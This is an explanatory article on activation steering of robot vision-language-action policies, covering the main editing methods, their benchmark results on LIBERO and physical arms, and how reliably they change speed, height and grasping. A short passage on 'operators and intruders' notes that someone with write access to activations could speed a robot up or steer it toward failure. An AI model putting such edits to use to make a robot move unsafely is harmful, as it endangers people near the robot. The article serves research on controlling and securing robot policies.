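# Activation steering of embodied agents as a safety control or an attack surface

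## What is activation steering, and where in a robot does it act?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each input. The network's weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same. Researchers developed the technique mostly on language models, where an edit can shift the tone of generated text or suppress a harmful answer. Since 2025, several groups have tried it on models that control robots, where an edit changes the robot's physical movements.

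Most of those models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a policy (a model that turns what a robot observes into its next actions) built on a network already trained on images and text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts common to modern VLAs: a visual encoder that turns camera images into vectors, a language backbone that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into robot commands.

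### One control cycle

Suppose a robot arm is told to put a bowl on a plate. A camera supplies an image, and some robots also supply their joint angles. The visual encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A small projector network then maps those vectors into the space the backbone uses for words, so that image patches and words form one sequence of vectors, called tokens.

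The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector that passes up the stack, and each layer computes an update and adds it. This running vector is the residual stream. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the process as

$$X_{\ell+1} = \mathsf{T}_{\ell+1}(X_\ell), \qquad a = \phi(X_1, \dots, X_L),$$

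where $X_\ell$ holds the vectors of all tokens after layer $\ell$, $\mathsf{T}$ is a layer, and $\phi$ is whatever turns the internal vectors into an action $a$. Part of each layer's update comes from its feed-forward sublayer. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write that part as a sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$: every neuron $i$ contributes a fixed direction $v_i$, and the input determines only the amount $m_i$. Steering acts on these quantities. Someone who alters $X_\ell$ or a few of the $m_i$ at one layer alters the material that every later layer works with, and so the action.

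The decoder then outputs a movement, the robot's low-level controllers carry it out, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. This feedback is the main difference from steering a chatbot. The new image shows a scene that the edit has already changed, so a small push in the wrong direction can grow over a long task, and no content filter can undo a collision. Another difficulty is that some behavior, such as speed, spans several cycles. Babu and colleagues point out that the policy they steer computes each output from the current observation alone. No single pass through the network therefore computes speed, and a neuron whose direction correlates with speed may still give no real control over it.

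### How the movement comes out

VLAs differ in the last step, which affects what an edit can reach and how soon. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name that several steering studies use. Each action has seven dimensions, and the developers divided the range of each, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins. They then replaced the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary with tokens for these bins. The model generates an action one token at a time, producing about six actions per second on a single consumer graphics card. An edit to the backbone directly shifts the probabilities of the action tokens.

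The company Physical Intelligence took another route with its model $\pi_0$. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, attached a separate "action expert" of about 300 million parameters to a 3-billion-parameter image-and-text model. The expert has weights of its own but draws on the backbone's activations through attention, the operation by which tokens in a transformer exchange information. It produces continuous numbers by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, developers blend a demonstrated batch of movements $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $A^\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$, and the network learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps,

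$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o_t), \qquad \delta = 0.1,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the learned direction and $o_t$ the current observation. The outcome is an action chunk, a batch of 50 future movements.

The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The robot then executes part of the chunk before the model runs again. The faster robots that Black and colleagues tested execute 25 movements in half a second, and the slower ones execute 16 in 0.8 seconds. An edit made just after the robot starts executing a chunk therefore has no effect until the next chunk, unless other software discards the remaining movements. But because the system computes the backbone's response to the observation once and reuses it in all ten steps, an edit to the backbone affects the entire chunk.

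The successor, $\pi_{0.5}$, first writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and its action expert then works from that subtask instead of the overall instruction (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *$\pi_{0.5}$*). Steering could in principle change the chosen subtask, the way the arm carries it out, or both. The model sends target positions to the joints 50 times a second, and simple feedback controllers track them "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection". In that set-up, nothing downstream of the network would detect that a steered arm was about to hit a cupboard.

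Models with similar names can have different designs. For example, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that replaces the token output with a small network producing continuous values. Newer systems keep the separate action head and enlarge it or its backbone. The action expert in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) has 860 million parameters, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales the flow-matching design up to 552 billion parameters in total, with four steps per chunk instead of ten. Steering research has mostly focused on the backbone. Buurmeijer and colleagues leave the action expert for future work, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) has begun to trace how wording affects computation inside the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ and the action decoder of another robot model, GR00T N1.7.

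Both designs differ from a robot in which a language model only plans. In SayCan, an early system, the language model serves as a high-level planner, and in Code as Policies it writes robot programs. Steering such a planner changes text, which a programmer can inspect or reject before other software turns it into motion. In a VLA, steering changes joint or gripper movements with no readable command in between, except for the subtask line in models like $\pi_{0.5}$. A result on a steered planner is therefore weak evidence about a steered VLA.

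### Steering and its alternatives

The simplest recipe needs two sets of inputs, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the standard form for language models. Record the activations at a chosen layer for both sets, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v.$$

Here the $b_j$ come from inputs with the wanted behaviour and the $a_i$ from inputs with the unwanted behaviour. The difference $v$ is the steering vector. While the model runs, the operator multiplies $v$ by the steering strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to each incoming activation $x$. The same vector can have different effects in different situations, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, because the effect depends on the activation it is added to and on how later layers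 process the result.

The simplest alternative to steering is to change the robot's prompt, which needs no access to the model's internals. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that plain prompting often outperformed steering in language models on the AxBench test, and presents its own method as the first learned one to beat prompting consistently. On robots, steering has tended to do better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), the first work to steer a physical robot arm this way, found that adding a word such as "low" to the prompt had less effect than editing activations. The test somewhat favoured steering, though, because the model had been fine-tuned on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, with those differences deliberately left out of the prompts. It therefore had little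 chance to learn how the added word should affect its movements.

The established way to teach a robot a new behavior is to change the model's weights, usually by training it further on demonstrations. This takes data and computing time, and the change lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. By contrast, an operator can turn a steering edit on for one pass through the network and off for the next.

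The last option is to filter the network's output without changing the network. Buurmeijer and colleagues ran the most useful comparison. In simulation, they required $\pi_{0.5}$ to lift objects no higher than 10 centimetres during transport, or at least 20 centimetres in other trials, and ran each method 100 times. Prompting made no meaningful difference. Sampling as many as 100 candidate chunks and picking one that complied met the limit in fewer than 10% of runs and raised the median computing time by 583%. Steering met the limits far more often, retained high task success and added about 1% to the computing time. Clipping, which overwrites any commanded motion that breaks the limit, also did well, with a 4-centimetre safety margin for the lower bound.

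An output filter is the simpler tool for a rule that can be stated in coordinates, such as a height limit. It has less of an advantage when the rule concerns what the robot is doing and not just where its gripper is. In a hardware test by Buurmeijer and colleagues, the robot had to pick up a mug full of coffee by the handle, since a grasp at the rim would put a gripper finger in the drink. A height limit doesn't specify which part of the mug to grasp. The unmodified model used the handle in 14% of 50 runs, a better prompt raised that to 46%, and steering raised it to 74%. About a quarter of the steered runs still reached for the rim, and the team suggests using steering alongside output filters that provide guarantees.

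### The maze-solving network

The idea of steering an agent rather than a text generator goes back to a much smaller model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that takes in a picture of a maze and outputs a step up, down, left or right, or no step. Another team had trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always within the top-right $5 \times 5$ squares during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes where the two routes diverged.

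To build their "cheese vector", Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without it. They recorded the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network and subtracted the second set from the first. One pair of images was enough, without averaging or further training. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the agent's probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork dropped substantially, and in many mazes the agent behaved as though the cheese were not there.

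The cheese vector worked only when subtracted. Adding it should have made the agent more drawn to cheese, but it had no effect. A second vector, built to draw the agent to the top-right corner, worked when added but had no opposite effect when subtracted. Changing the strength of either vector made no appreciable difference. The cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly hid the cheese at one location, a much narrower effect than removing the agent's goal, though in a few mazes the result didn't fit that description either.

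In the same study, Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by editing activations by hand. Eleven of the layer's 128 channels tracked the cheese's position, and setting a single activation to +5.5 often sent the agent towards the matching spot in the maze. They measured the average per-step probability that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square. On mid-sized mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of finding the cheese that the edits didn't affect. Robot policies are larger by a factor of about a thousand or more, and an operator has no reason to expect that the edits found so far cover everything in them either.

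### LIBERO and the two success rates

Most steering results on robots come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study whether a robot that learns new tasks forgets the old ones. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Three ten-task suites each vary one thing: the spatial arrangement (LIBERO-Spatial), the objects (LIBERO-Object) or the goal (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining hundred tasks mix these, and ten of them, known as LIBERO-Long, require longer sequences of actions. Steering researchers instead take a policy already fine-tuned on LIBERO and run it on these tasks with and without an edit.

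The usual measure is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the assigned task. The simulator checks a list of conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open", and ends the trial when all of them hold, so a trial can count as a success even if the arm knocks over a mug on the way. Even without steering, the OpenVLA version that Babu and colleagues used succeeded in only 71.37% of trials. Strong steering at a fixed strength brought that rate as low as 1.8%.

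Safety studies also measure the attack success rate, the share of trials in which a model does the harmful thing that someone requested or an attacker intended. Either rate can mislead on its own. For example, an edit that leaves the arm twitching in place will bring the attack success rate close to zero, and only the task success rate on harmless instructions will show that the robot can no longer do its ordinary tasks.

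Results on LIBERO may also overstate how well steering works. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could predict a policy's upcoming actions from its activations, and its accuracy was roughly a third lower on DROID, a dataset from real robots, than on LIBERO. A possible reason, they suggest, is that policies fine-tuned on LIBERO learn a fairly rigid mapping from situation to movement. Noisier real-world data could also explain the drop.

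### Operators and intruders

Everything above requires write access, the ability to change activations in a running model. A person who can only type instructions or hold objects up to the camera does not have it. With write access, the edit is small. Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA through a few neurons whose directions matched words like "slow". They used a software hook that overwrites those neurons' activations with a constant as the model runs. To steer towards "fast", they used the same hook with a different list of neurons.

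An intruder who gains the write access that an operator uses to slow a robot can therefore try to speed it up. This access exposes the entire policy but not the emergency stop, which halts the robot independently of its normal controller. The computer that holds the activations may not be on the robot. In the $\pi_0$ work, the model for the mobile robot ran on a separate machine and sent movements over Wi-Fi, adding 13 milliseconds per chunk.

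## How do the main steering methods work on robot policies?

An operator who can edit a policy's activations still has to decide which ones to change and by how much. Häon and colleagues look for neurons whose output resembles a word such as "slow" and force them on. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit a formula that estimates a quantity such as speed from the activations, then make the smallest change to the activations that brings the estimate within a limit. Two later methods use stored examples. COAST compares activations from successful and failed runs, and DiMaS compares activations from opposite behaviors, such as slow and fast movements.

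### Clamping neurons that match a word

Each feed-forward neuron contributes a fixed direction $v_i$, which has the same number of dimensions as the vectors from which the model chooses its next token. Häon and colleagues could therefore score every token in the vocabulary against $v_i$ and list the highest-scoring ones. Many of the lists are easy to interpret. The top tokens for one neuron in $\pi_0$ include "tough", "strength" and "strong", and those for several neurons in OpenVLA include "up" in various capitalisations.

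Robot training, which teaches the policy to output only action tokens, could have erased such neurons. To test this, the team randomly sampled ten neurons from every layer of $\pi_0$ and ten from every layer of the image-and-text model it is built on. They counted a neuron as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens fitted a common pattern. The two models had similar proportions of meaningful neurons, and the team estimated that robot training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons for predicting actions.

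To steer, the operator picks a set $S$ of neurons that share a meaning, either by hand or with a clustering algorithm, and overwrites their amounts $m_i$ with a constant:

$$\tilde m_i = \begin{cases}\alpha & i \in S\\ m_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \Delta x = \sum_{i\in S} (\alpha - m_i)\,v_i .$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the change in the sublayer's output. With $\alpha = 10$, a neuron at 0.3 rises to 10 and one at 12 falls to 10. The constant stays the same for the whole task, so this is static steering. The method needs no additional training data, which is its main attraction in robotics, where demonstrations are expensive.

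In simulation, the team ran OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, ten times each, steering groups of 10 or 20 neurons with constants from 2 to 20. The "fast" groups moved the gripper 27.73% further than the "slow" groups on average, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. Standardised effect sizes ranged from slightly below zero to 1.419. The 27.73% figure compares two steered conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the "slow" neurons slowing the arm and how much from the "fast" neurons speeding it up. Distance moved also doesn't show whether the robot still completed its tasks.

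The effect also depended on where in the network the clamped neurons sat. Clamping groups meaning "up" shifted the gripper by an average of 0.098 when the neurons came from all layers, 0.086 when they came from only the later half, and 0.007 when they came from only the earlier half.

The hardware test used a six-jointed UR5 arm and $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant of $\pi_0$ that outputs action tokens. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it at three different heights, and another on 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at three different speeds. For each condition, they chose the six neurons whose top tokens best matched a keyword, clamped their activations to 10, and did ten runs.

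Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Steering the "high" neurons, the "fast" neurons, or six randomly chosen neurons gave results similar to no intervention. The team suggests that the unsteered policy may already move high and fast, which would leave little room to push it further.

The speed result is weaker than the height result because the arm carried out the steered movements only in the height test. In the speed test, the software computed the steered movements at every step, but the arm executed only the unsteered ones. The policy therefore received the same images in every condition, but the steered policy never had to respond to the results of its own slower movements. The test shows that clamping makes the policy output smaller movements in scenes that an unsteered robot has reached, but not whether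 a steered robot would have put the seal on the plate.

The words in the lists also don't always match the neurons' labels. Three of the six "slow" neurons mostly favour "safe" and its variants, because the team searched for both keywords. One of the six "low" neurons has "high" as its second token. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

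One response is to look for cleaner units than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, tried this on the gripper of a simulated robot told to put a carrot on a plate. They collected pairs of similar scenes that called for opening or closing the gripper, averaged the difference in features, and added a multiple of it before reconstruction:

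$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}(z + \alpha v) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The steered policy opened the gripper more often. Feature 4909 alone produced much of this effect, but amplifying it also raised several other features, weakly and persistently. The autoencoder was trained on a text-only version of the policy's language model, not on robot data. Because $x'$ replaces the original activation, the policy loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even at $\alpha = 0$. The study by Khan and colleagues is a proof of concept, since it tested only one yes-or-no behaviour and used no physical robot.

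### The smallest edit that meets a limit

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from movements instead of words. They pass recorded robot data through the policy, save the activations $x$ at each layer, and fit a linear formula that estimates a feature $\zeta$ from them:

$$\zeta = W^\top x + b .$$

The feature can be a position, a gripper opening or a movement the policy is about to make. At run time the operator sets a permitted range, from $\zeta_{\min}$ to $\zeta_{\max}$. If the estimate is inside the range, the software leaves the activation alone. If it is above the range, the software adds the shortest vector that brings the estimate back to the limit,

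$$u = (\zeta_{\max} - \zeta)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

and it does the same with $\zeta_{\min}$ if the estimate is too low.

A toy example with two activations shows the arithmetic. Let $W = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, and suppose the current activations are $x = (0.1, 0.05)$. The estimated speed is $3 \times 0.1 + 4 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ metres per second. The operator has set a cap of 0.25, so the estimate must fall by 0.25. Since $\lVert W\rVert^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, the edit is

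$$u = \frac{-0.25}{25}\,(3,4) = (-0.03, -0.04).$$

The new activations are $(0.07, 0.01)$, and the formula gives $0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25$. The edit points along $W$ because any movement at right angles to $W$ would change the activations without changing the estimate. If the estimate had been 0.2, there would have been no edit.

This method disturbs the policy less than a clamp does, and its strength adapts to each activation. The software calculates that strength from the policy's activations and never measures how the arm moves, so this still isn't closed-loop steering.

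The mathematics guarantees the estimate but not the robot's movement, because the later layers that produce the movement may not respond to the edited activation as the formula predicts. The team checked this by adding offsets of increasing size at one layer at a time. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the commanded wrist rotation and gripper movement changed smoothly with the size of the offset. In OpenVLA, the gripper movement followed the offset less cleanly, and the rotation did not follow it reliably. The offsets also had less effect in deeper layers, where the activations are larger and an offset of the same size is a relatively smaller change.

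Buurmeijer and colleagues made the difference between models a main finding in the version of their paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They report that a linear formula reads action-related features accurately in $\pi_{0.5}$ but poorly in OpenVLA. An operator therefore can't assume that the method will work on a new policy, though checking the formula on recorded data takes little effort and doesn't require moving a robot.

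The team then let $\pi_{0.5}$ act on its steered outputs, in ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with ten runs each. Three features gave three somewhat different results:

- **Gripper.** Steering kept the gripper open or closed as required almost perfectly, with task success above 90%.
- **Height.** Steering kept the gripper above or below its starting height almost perfectly, with a modest drop in success.
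- **Speed.** Steering slowed the arm reliably but sped it up less accurately. Success hardly changed.

The height limit applied only for the first 15 steps and the speed limit only for the first 25, so that the robot could then finish its task. This makes sense for a robot that must eventually reach down to a table, but it makes the success rates look better than they would under a permanent limit. The lifting limits described earlier were also temporary, applying only while the robot was carrying an object.

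In the coffee-mug test, steering made a physical robot arm, of the kind used to record the DROID dataset, far more likely to use the handle. Of the four methods, this one has the broadest evidence from robots that carried out the steered movements. However, Buurmeijer and colleagues say that guarantees about an edit's effects are crucial for safety-critical use and are still unfinished work.

### Filtering activations with successful and failed runs

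Some goals, such as making a robot fail less often, don't correspond to a measurable quantity like height. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) collect 15 runs of a task, label each as a success or a failure, and save activations from one layer of the part of the policy that generates actions. They use these to build a matrix, then multiply the activations by it during later runs.

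The ingredient is a conceptor, a matrix that lets through the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and damps the others. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of the set, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$, the aperture, sets how much variation a direction needs in order to pass. A direction with variance $\lambda$ gets the score $\lambda / (\lambda + a^{-2})$. With $a = 1$, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 0.11 gives about 0.1.

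The researchers compute one conceptor for successes, $C_s$, and one for failures, $C_f$. They then combine them with a soft version of Boolean logic, in which "not $C$" is $I - C$ and "$A$ and $B$" is $(A^{-1} + B^{-1} - I)^{-1}$. The combination they want is "success and not failure":

$$C_{\text{steer}} = \left(C_s^{-1} + (I - C_f)^{-1} - I\right)^{-1}.$$

If a direction scores 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures, its "not failure" score is 0.9, and its combined score is $1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 - 1) \approx 0.82$. A direction that scores 0.9 in both sets has a combined score of only $1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.1 - 1) \approx 0.10$, even though the successful runs use it heavily.

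Applying this matrix in full would wipe out much of what the policy needs, so the software blends it with the identity:

$$h' = \left[(1-\beta)\,I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\right] h .$$

The steering strength $\beta$ was usually 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, the direction typical of success keeps 98% of its size and the shared direction keeps 91%. The edit only weakens what is already in the activation, reducing most directions a little and leaving those that stand out in the successful runs almost unchanged. In Miao and colleagues' plots, the average steered activation moves towards the average of successful unsteered runs.

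Fitting a separate matrix for each of the ten flow-matching steps raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Long from 43% to 80%. The standard method from language models, which adds the difference between the average activations of successful and failed runs, raised it only to 47%. Further training the policy on the same 15 runs instead lowered it to 40%, probably because the policy overfitted to so few runs.

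These numbers come from partly trained policies. Fully trained ones rarely fail on LIBERO, which leaves too few failures to compare with successes, so the team used checkpoints from early in fine-tuning. The results from RoboCasa, a simulator that changes the kitchen layout and objects from run to run, are a better guide to how steering affects a fully trained policy. Steering a fully trained GR00T N1.5 there raised its success rate from 59% to 75%. On a physical robot with the DROID set-up, the average gain over three tasks was more than 40 percentage points, with 15 trials per task.

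To check whether any mild damping would have the same effect, the researchers tested a matrix with the same pattern of strong and weak scores but random directions. Across 26 tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, the random matrix lowered success by 3 points, even with the best setting found for each task. The average-difference vector raised success by 10 points and COAST raised it by 22, though using the best settings inflates all three results. The choice of directions evidently matters, and the single direction in the average-difference vector captures only part of the benefit. The researchers estimate that the useful directions make up about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions in the layer they steered.

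Much of the information seems to come from the failed runs. On four MetaWorld tasks where another policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, had failed all 16 of its runs, there were no successes to learn from, so the team used "not failure" alone. Success rates rose above zero on three of the four tasks, reaching 38% on one. A matrix fitted on one task also helped on another more often when the failures on the two tasks were similar, but similarity between the successes made no difference.

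COAST's value for safety depends on how the runs are labelled. LIBERO's success checks don't cover damage along the way, so steering towards success would do nothing to prevent it. An operator could label runs as safe or unsafe instead, but Miao and colleagues tested only task completion. They also warn that the same calculation could produce a matrix that steers a robot towards failure.

### Matching whole distributions

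Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, also steer named features such as speed, but argue that adding a vector is the wrong kind of edit for policies that use flow matching. For speed, their method instead learns how to change each activation from slow movement so that it resembles one from fast movement.

To prepare, the researchers run the policy and save activations from a late layer of the action expert at every flow-matching step, along with the speed of the movement each activation led to. They keep the activations that led to the slowest quarter and the fastest quarter of movements. Then they solve an optimal transport problem, matching the activations in one group to those in the other to minimize the total squared distance between pairs. This takes roughly 85 minutes for about 3,500 activations per group and is done only once.

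During a task, a linear classifier first checks whether the current activation $h$ already looks fast. If so, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise it finds the nearest stored slow activation, $P(h)$, looks up where the matching sends it, $\mathcal{T}(P(h))$, and moves part of the way there:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathcal{T}(P(h)).$$

The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the policy would continue from an activation that depends only on the nearest stored example, losing everything specific to the current scene. Success fell sharply at high strengths, as one would expect, and the team settled on 0.5. Slowing the robot works the same way with the groups swapped. The lookup takes at most about 6 milliseconds per prediction.

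An invented example shows what the matching adds. Suppose the slow activations are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the fast ones are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, so the first coordinate separates slow from fast. The difference between the averages is $(1, 0)$, and adding it moves the slow points to $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. A linear classifier would now classify them as fast, but each is still 2 units from the nearest activation that led to a fast movement. Optimal transport instead sends $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ and $(0, -1)$ to $(1, -3)$.

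Khayatan and colleagues saw something similar in SmolVLA, a small VLA. In the later flow-matching steps, a linear classifier separated slow from fast activations in the action expert with almost 100% accuracy. But the two sets of activations had differently shaped distributions, and shifting one along the classifier's direction never made it match the other. They describe such features as "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable".

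On three LIBERO suites, DiMaS changed the average speed of both $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA in the intended direction and mostly preserved task success. It also changed the total vertical distance the gripper travelled in $\pi_{0.5}$, but this reduced success more. On LIBERO-Object, for example, steering towards less vertical movement kept the gripper too low to lift objects into the basket. On the longer LIBERO-Long tasks, slowing the robot reduced success from 96% to 90%.

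The edit carried over to new tasks fairly well when the aim was to slow the robot down. Activations from one task suite usually slowed the robot in another, although for $\pi_{0.5}$ the effect on LIBERO-Goal, the most varied suite, did not reach the team's significance threshold. The choice of layer mattered more. Edits in late layers worked, but edits meant to slow $\pi_{0.5}$ sped it up when applied in early and middle layers. All of these tests were run in simulation.

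### Are linear edits enough?

Khayatan and colleagues also tested linear edits directly. One of their baselines follows the method of Buurmeijer and colleagues, which fits a linear formula to estimate the feature and then makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the estimate to a target. In their tests, this baseline often had no significant effect, and attempts to raise and to lower a feature sometimes moved it in the same direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues had reported near-perfect control of the same policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, in the same simulator, but the two sets of tests differ in several ways.

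| | Linear edits by Buurmeijer and colleagues | Linear baselines by Khayatan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the policy edited | Backbone | Backbone or action expert |
| Features | Gripper opening, gripper height, speed | Average speed, total vertical distance travelled |
| Target | Anywhere inside a set range | The 25th or 75th percentile of the feature |
| When active | First 15 or 25 steps, or while carrying an object | Throughout the task, unless the feature is already present |
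| Measure | Compliance with the limit, and task success | Change in the feature over the whole run, and task success |

The features are probably the most important difference. Height and gripper opening have a direction (up or down, open or closed), but speed and total vertical distance do not, since moving left at 0.2 metres per second is as fast as moving right at 0.2. If an edit adds a leftward push of 0.1 to every movement, an arm moving right slows to 0.1, but an arm moving left speeds up to 0.3. Steering along a fixed direction inside the network could fail in the same way, which would explain why raising and lowering a feature sometimes had the same effect. If so, the two teams' findings about height hardly conflict, because Khayatan and colleagues never tried to hold the gripper above or below a given level.

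The results on speed are harder to reconcile, because Buurmeijer and colleagues reliably slowed the arm with a linear edit. The time window may explain the difference. In the first 25 steps of similar pick-and-place tasks, the arm probably makes similar movements each time, so a push in one direction would usually oppose them. Over a whole task, the arm reaches, lifts, carries and lowers, and no single push opposes all of these movements. Neither team tested this explanation, but it could be tested by running both methods on the same tasks, once for 25 steps and once to the end.

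Khayatan and colleagues also criticize the linear method for having to pause to preserve task success. This accurately describes the experiments, but the need to pause is less clearly a weakness of linear edits. A robot steered to stay high can't pick anything up from a table, whichever method is used, and DiMaS lost success on LIBERO-Object for much the same reason. The COAST results give some independent support to the criticism of single directions, since adding one vector recovered only part of the gain. But COAST aims at task success, which may well depend on more things at once than gripper height does.

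The case against linear edits is therefore strongest when a feature has no direction and must be controlled over a whole task. In simulation, the linear method has enforced a height limit during one phase of a task. It is also simpler to inspect, because an operator can read the estimate and the size of the edit at every step. DiMaS gives the operator only a matching between thousands of stored activations.

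Häon and colleagues, Buurmeijer and colleagues, and Khayatan and colleagues all found it easier to slow a robot than to speed it up. Buurmeijer and colleagues point to a lack of fast movements in the training data. Khayatan and colleagues note that successful runs already slow down before a grasp, so steering towards slower movement reinforces what the policy already does. The evidence on height is mixed. The "high" neurons had no effect on the UR5, and increasing vertical travel was the hardest change for DiMaS, but linear edits kept $\pi_{0.5}$ above a minimum height about as well as they kept it below a maximum.

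## How reliably does steering change what a robot does?

Steering a robot arm to move more slowly is reliable if the arm's movement changes, it slows down rather than speeding up, it slows by about the right amount, and it still finishes its task. Steering can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Early demonstrations mostly checked one or two of them, and later, more complete measurements are less encouraging.

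### What happens as the strength goes up

Babu and colleagues tested Häon and colleagues' clamping method, which fixes neurons matched to words at a constant value, on OpenVLA. They ran 20 trials of each of the 40 tasks in four LIBERO suites. In one experiment they tried to raise the gripper, and in another they tried to speed up the arm. When they clamped the neurons to a value of 20, average task success fell from 71.37% to 27.37% in the height experiment and to 1.8% in the speed experiment.

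Steering at strength 20 was meant to raise the arm, but it lowered the gripper's average height in all four suites, by 3.6 centimetres on average. Steering meant to speed up the arm raised its average speed in two suites, from 11.3 to 12.7 centimetres per second on LIBERO-Long and from 14.0 to 14.5 on LIBERO-Goal. It lowered average speed in the other two, from 14.2 to 10.2 on LIBERO-Object and from 17.5 to 11.9 on LIBERO-Spatial.

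These averages partly reflect the failures, since an arm that gets stuck near the table lowers both. Babu and colleagues therefore also measured how far the arm's speed exceeded 20 centimetres per second, ignoring slower moments, and this excess rose in all four suites. The arm probably moved in abrupt bursts separated by long slow stretches.

Their preferred measure of height can instead overstate the effect of steering, because it adds up the height above a threshold over the whole trial. A robot that never finishes can therefore score higher than one that finishes quickly. On X-VLA, another policy, steering at strength 20 nearly quadrupled this score while the average height fell slightly and task success dropped from 59% to 25%.

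Weaker clamps reduced task success less but also had little of the intended effect. At strength 10, the average height stayed within 1.5 centimetres of the unsteered level in every suite, and success was 71%. In the speed experiment, the same strength cut success to 58% without making the arm faster on average. A strength between 10 and 20 might raise the arm without disrupting the task, but these tests provide no evidence of one.

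### Adjusting the strength during a task

CTRL-STEER, the method that Babu and colleagues propose, replaces the constant with a strength that changes at every step. Their simpler version uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering that also runs thermostats and cruise control. The controller compares the measured height or speed $c^t$ with a target $c^*$ and calculates the strength $\alpha^t$ from the error:

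$$\alpha^t = K_P\, e^t + K_I\, S^t + K_D\, \Delta^t .$$

Here $e^t$ is the error, meaning the target minus the measured value, $S^t$ is the sum of all errors so far, and $\Delta^t$ is the change in the error since the previous step. The letters in PID stand for the three terms:

- **Proportional.** The strength rises with the current error, so an arm far below its target gets a bigger push than one close to it.
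- **Integral.** The strength also rises with the sum of all errors so far. If a moderate push has not closed the gap, the push keeps growing.
- **Derivative.** This term depends on how the error has changed since the previous step. It weakens the push when the gap is closing quickly, which helps to prevent overshoot, and strengthens it when the gap is widening.

The team set the proportional, integral and derivative gains to 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0 and kept the steering strength between 0 and 20. For height, the target was twice the gripper's starting height. If the gripper starts at 0.5 metres, the target is 1.0 metres, the first error is 0.5 and the strength is $4 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.25$. If the gripper then rises by one centimetre per step for ten steps, the error falls to 0.4 and the proportional term to 1.6. But the eleven errors so far add up to 4.95, so the integral term is about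 2.48, and the derivative term subtracts 0.01. The strength is now about 4.07, nearly double its starting value, although the gripper is closer to its target.

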